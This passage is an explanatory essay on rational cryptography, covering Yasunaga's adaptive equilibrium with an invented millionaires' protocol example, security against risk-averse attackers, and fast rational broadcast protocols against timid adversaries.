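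This is more natural in one respect, because the guess comes after the run and a rational Alice would use the information she has. But it also assumes she knows a lot, since the guess algorithm may depend on which program Bob is running, and a real Alice might not notice that he has deviated. Strictly speaking, the alternative isn't a Nash equilibrium either, because Alice's guess may change along with Bob's program.

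### An attack that the weaker notion lets pass

The following protocol is an invented illustration. Each millionaire has a signed statement from the bank, and the programs compare the two amounts securely. The programmers have left in a test mode, in which a program that receives the other party's signed statement sends back its own, and the comparison then continues as usual. An honest program never sends its statement first.

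Bob can attack by sending his statement, which gets him Alice's.

| Bob | Alice's guess | Bob is right | Alice is right | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest and tosses a coin | Any | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Sends his statement | Coin toss | 1 | ½ | 1.5 |
| Sends his statement | Reads it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The protocol is not an equilibrium under the original definition, which allows us to assume that Alice tosses a coin. Under the alternative, Bob gains nothing from the attack, because Alice may read the statement. He can't do better by attacking only when he owns 2 million, since she could then infer from his silence that he owns 4 million. The same argument applies to Alice with the roles reversed. The protocol is therefore an adaptive equilibrium, although a malicious Bob can learn Alice's fortune whenever he likes.

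The result depends on the weights. If Bob cared twice as much about learning her fortune, honesty would give him 1 + 1 − ½ = 1.5 and the attack would give him 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, even if she read his statement.

The bank's signature is also essential. Without it, Bob could send a statement for 2 million in every run, whatever he owned. Alice's program would reply with her fortune, and she would learn nothing about his. The attack would bring him 1.5 against every guess. A sender who can open a commitment both ways avoids exposure in much the same way, by always committing to 0.

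The conditions on the amounts also have a gap, because they require all four comparisons to agree but don't require Bob's two possible amounts to differ. If both are 2 million, there is nothing for Alice to guess or for Bob to expose. Any attack on Alice's privacy then benefits Bob against every guess algorithm, provided he quits afterwards to keep *suc_B* at 1. Taken literally, the conditions therefore make the adaptive equilibrium as strong as standard security. It is weaker only if the possible amounts must differ and a party can't attack under a false amount.

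### Security against risk-averse attacks

Yasunaga proved that a protocol in adaptive equilibrium is correct, reveals nothing extra to honest parties, and protects each party against risk-averse attacks. An attack by Bob is risk-averse if it meets two conditions:

1. No efficient guess algorithm lets Alice guess his amount with probability noticeably different from ½.
2. The run ends with the right result, or stops early, as often as if he were honest.

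Here, a risk-averse attacker may gamble but won't expose its own secret or spoil the result. Yasunaga points out that the term has a different meaning in economics, where a risk-averse person prefers a certain payoff to a gamble with the same average. Not spoiling the result is fairly easy, because Bob can usually quit as soon as he has what he wants.

The proof has to find, for each failure of security, a deviation that pays whatever the opponent guesses:

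- Suppose an honest Bob can learn something about Alice's fortune. He replaces his coin toss with the better guess. His messages stay the same, so Alice's success rate doesn't change, whichever guess algorithm she uses.
- Suppose honest parties learn nothing, but the result is sometimes wrong. Alice quits at once. Bob is right half the time before and after, so she gains exactly the errors she avoids.
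- Suppose a risk-averse attack lets Bob guess correctly with probability ½ + ε. By the two conditions, it costs him nothing, so he gains ε against every guess algorithm.

With the default guess, the party who could pry deviates in the first case by starting to pry, whereas in the proof of the original theorem the victim of the leak deviates by quitting.

The theorem holds in one direction only. In the illustration, suppose a second fault makes Alice's program delete Bob's statement half the time before she can read it. Her best guess is then right with probability ¾, and the attack brings Bob 1 + 1 − ¾ = 1.25, so the protocol is no longer an adaptive equilibrium. But the attack still exposes something about Bob's fortune, so it isn't risk-averse, and the protocol is still secure against risk-averse attacks.

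### What the talk left open

Yasunaga thought the adaptive equilibrium could apply to many two-party computations, but left several questions open about the new kind of security: how large the real gap is between it and standard security, whether it allows more efficient protocols, and whether it becomes even weaker when many protocols run together.

On the first question, the argument about false amounts suggests that there is little or no gap unless something makes the parties use their true inputs.

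There is reason to expect problems when protocols are combined, because a secret can deter an attack only while it is still secret. Suppose Bob and Alice have already exchanged statements once, and they compare fortunes again after hers has changed but his has not. Bob now loses nothing by sending the same statement, so he can use the test mode freely. Psomas and colleagues similarly conclude that when a protocol relies on an assumption about behaviour, such as an honest majority, someone analysing a game that contains it cannot always ignore how the protocol works inside. An attacker's reluctance to expose a secret is also an assumption about behaviour.

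The talk also left open how to interpret simulation-based security in terms of games. The fairness definitions of Asharov and colleagues and the equivalence theorem of Halpern and Pass partly answer this question, but neither deals with attackers who want to protect their own secrets.

Higo and colleagues last revised their joint paper on OT and commitment a month before the talk, and Yasunaga's online publication list, *Papers*, still lists it as a manuscript. Yasunaga also wrote a follow-up with Higo and Tanaka on security against risk-averse adversaries, which was presented at a Japanese symposium in January 2018. In a curriculum vitae, Yasunaga (2023) lists it among technical reports rather than refereed papers.

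### Timid attackers and faster broadcast

The efficiency question has a clearer answer for the timid attackers of Fujita and colleagues, who worry about detection rather than their own secrets. In 2023, Yamashita and Yasunaga showed in *Rational Broadcast Protocols against Timid Adversaries* that protocols can need many fewer rounds of communication when attackers have this preference.

In a broadcast, a sender gives a message to a group, and an attacker may control up to t of the parties, including the sender. All honest parties must end up with the same message, which must be the sender's if the sender is honest. Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong proved that a protocol without random choices needs t + 1 rounds against a malicious attacker, even if everyone can sign messages. Yamashita and Yasunaga's protocol takes five rounds if the attacker does nothing, and at most t + 5 otherwise. With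 100 parties and t = 50, that means five rounds instead of 51, or up to 55 if the attacker interferes.

The protocol works as follows:

1. The sender signs the message and sends it to everyone.
2. Each party adds its own signature and sends the result to everyone.
3. A party that has t + 1 of these countersignatures for one message, and none for any other, signs the whole set and sends it on.
4. A party that has t + 1 such sets signs them and sends them on.
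5. A party that has t + 1 of these larger bundles accepts the message and stops.

Any t + 1 signatures include at least one from an honest party, who sent the same thing to everyone. So by the fifth round, a party that accepts the message knows that everyone else has the evidence for it too. Parties that don't get enough bundles continue with Dolev and Strong's slower protocol. If that fails too, they output a blank and accuse the sender of cheating.

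The attacker gains if honest parties disagree or accept a false message from an honest sender, and loses if anyone accuses a party it controls. Yamashita and Yasunaga call a protocol secure if it works against a harmless attacker and no attack gives the attacker higher utility than doing nothing. If nobody can forge signatures, no attacker can cause either kind of damage in their protocol, so an attack brings no benefit and may lead to an accusation.

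The attacker's timidity matters less here than the title suggests, because even a bold attacker couldn't cause this damage. It mainly gives a cheating sender a reason not to force the slow version. But it doesn't always prevent delay. Suppose the attacker controls 50 of the 100 parties and keeps them silent, while the sender is honest. The other 50 can never collect 51 countersignatures, so after 55 rounds they output blanks and accuse the honest sender. The attacker gets the same utility as it would by doing nothing, because a blank doesn't count as a false message and nobody has accused the attacker's parties. The protocol rules out such false accusations only if the attacker controls fewer than half the parties.

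Otomo and Yasunaga (2025), in *Revisiting Rational Broadcast Protocols*, confirmed that the protocol also withstands attackers who don't mind detection, and set out to repair the false accusations and the weak guarantee for honest senders. One of their new protocols takes four rounds against rational attackers and t + 4 against malicious ones. The other takes four rounds against attackers who avoid detection and t + 1 against malicious ones, which matches Dolev and Strong's minimum. For t = 50, if the attacker unexpectedly turns out to be malicious, the second protocol therefore takes 51 rounds, no more than a protocol designed for malicious attackers from the start.
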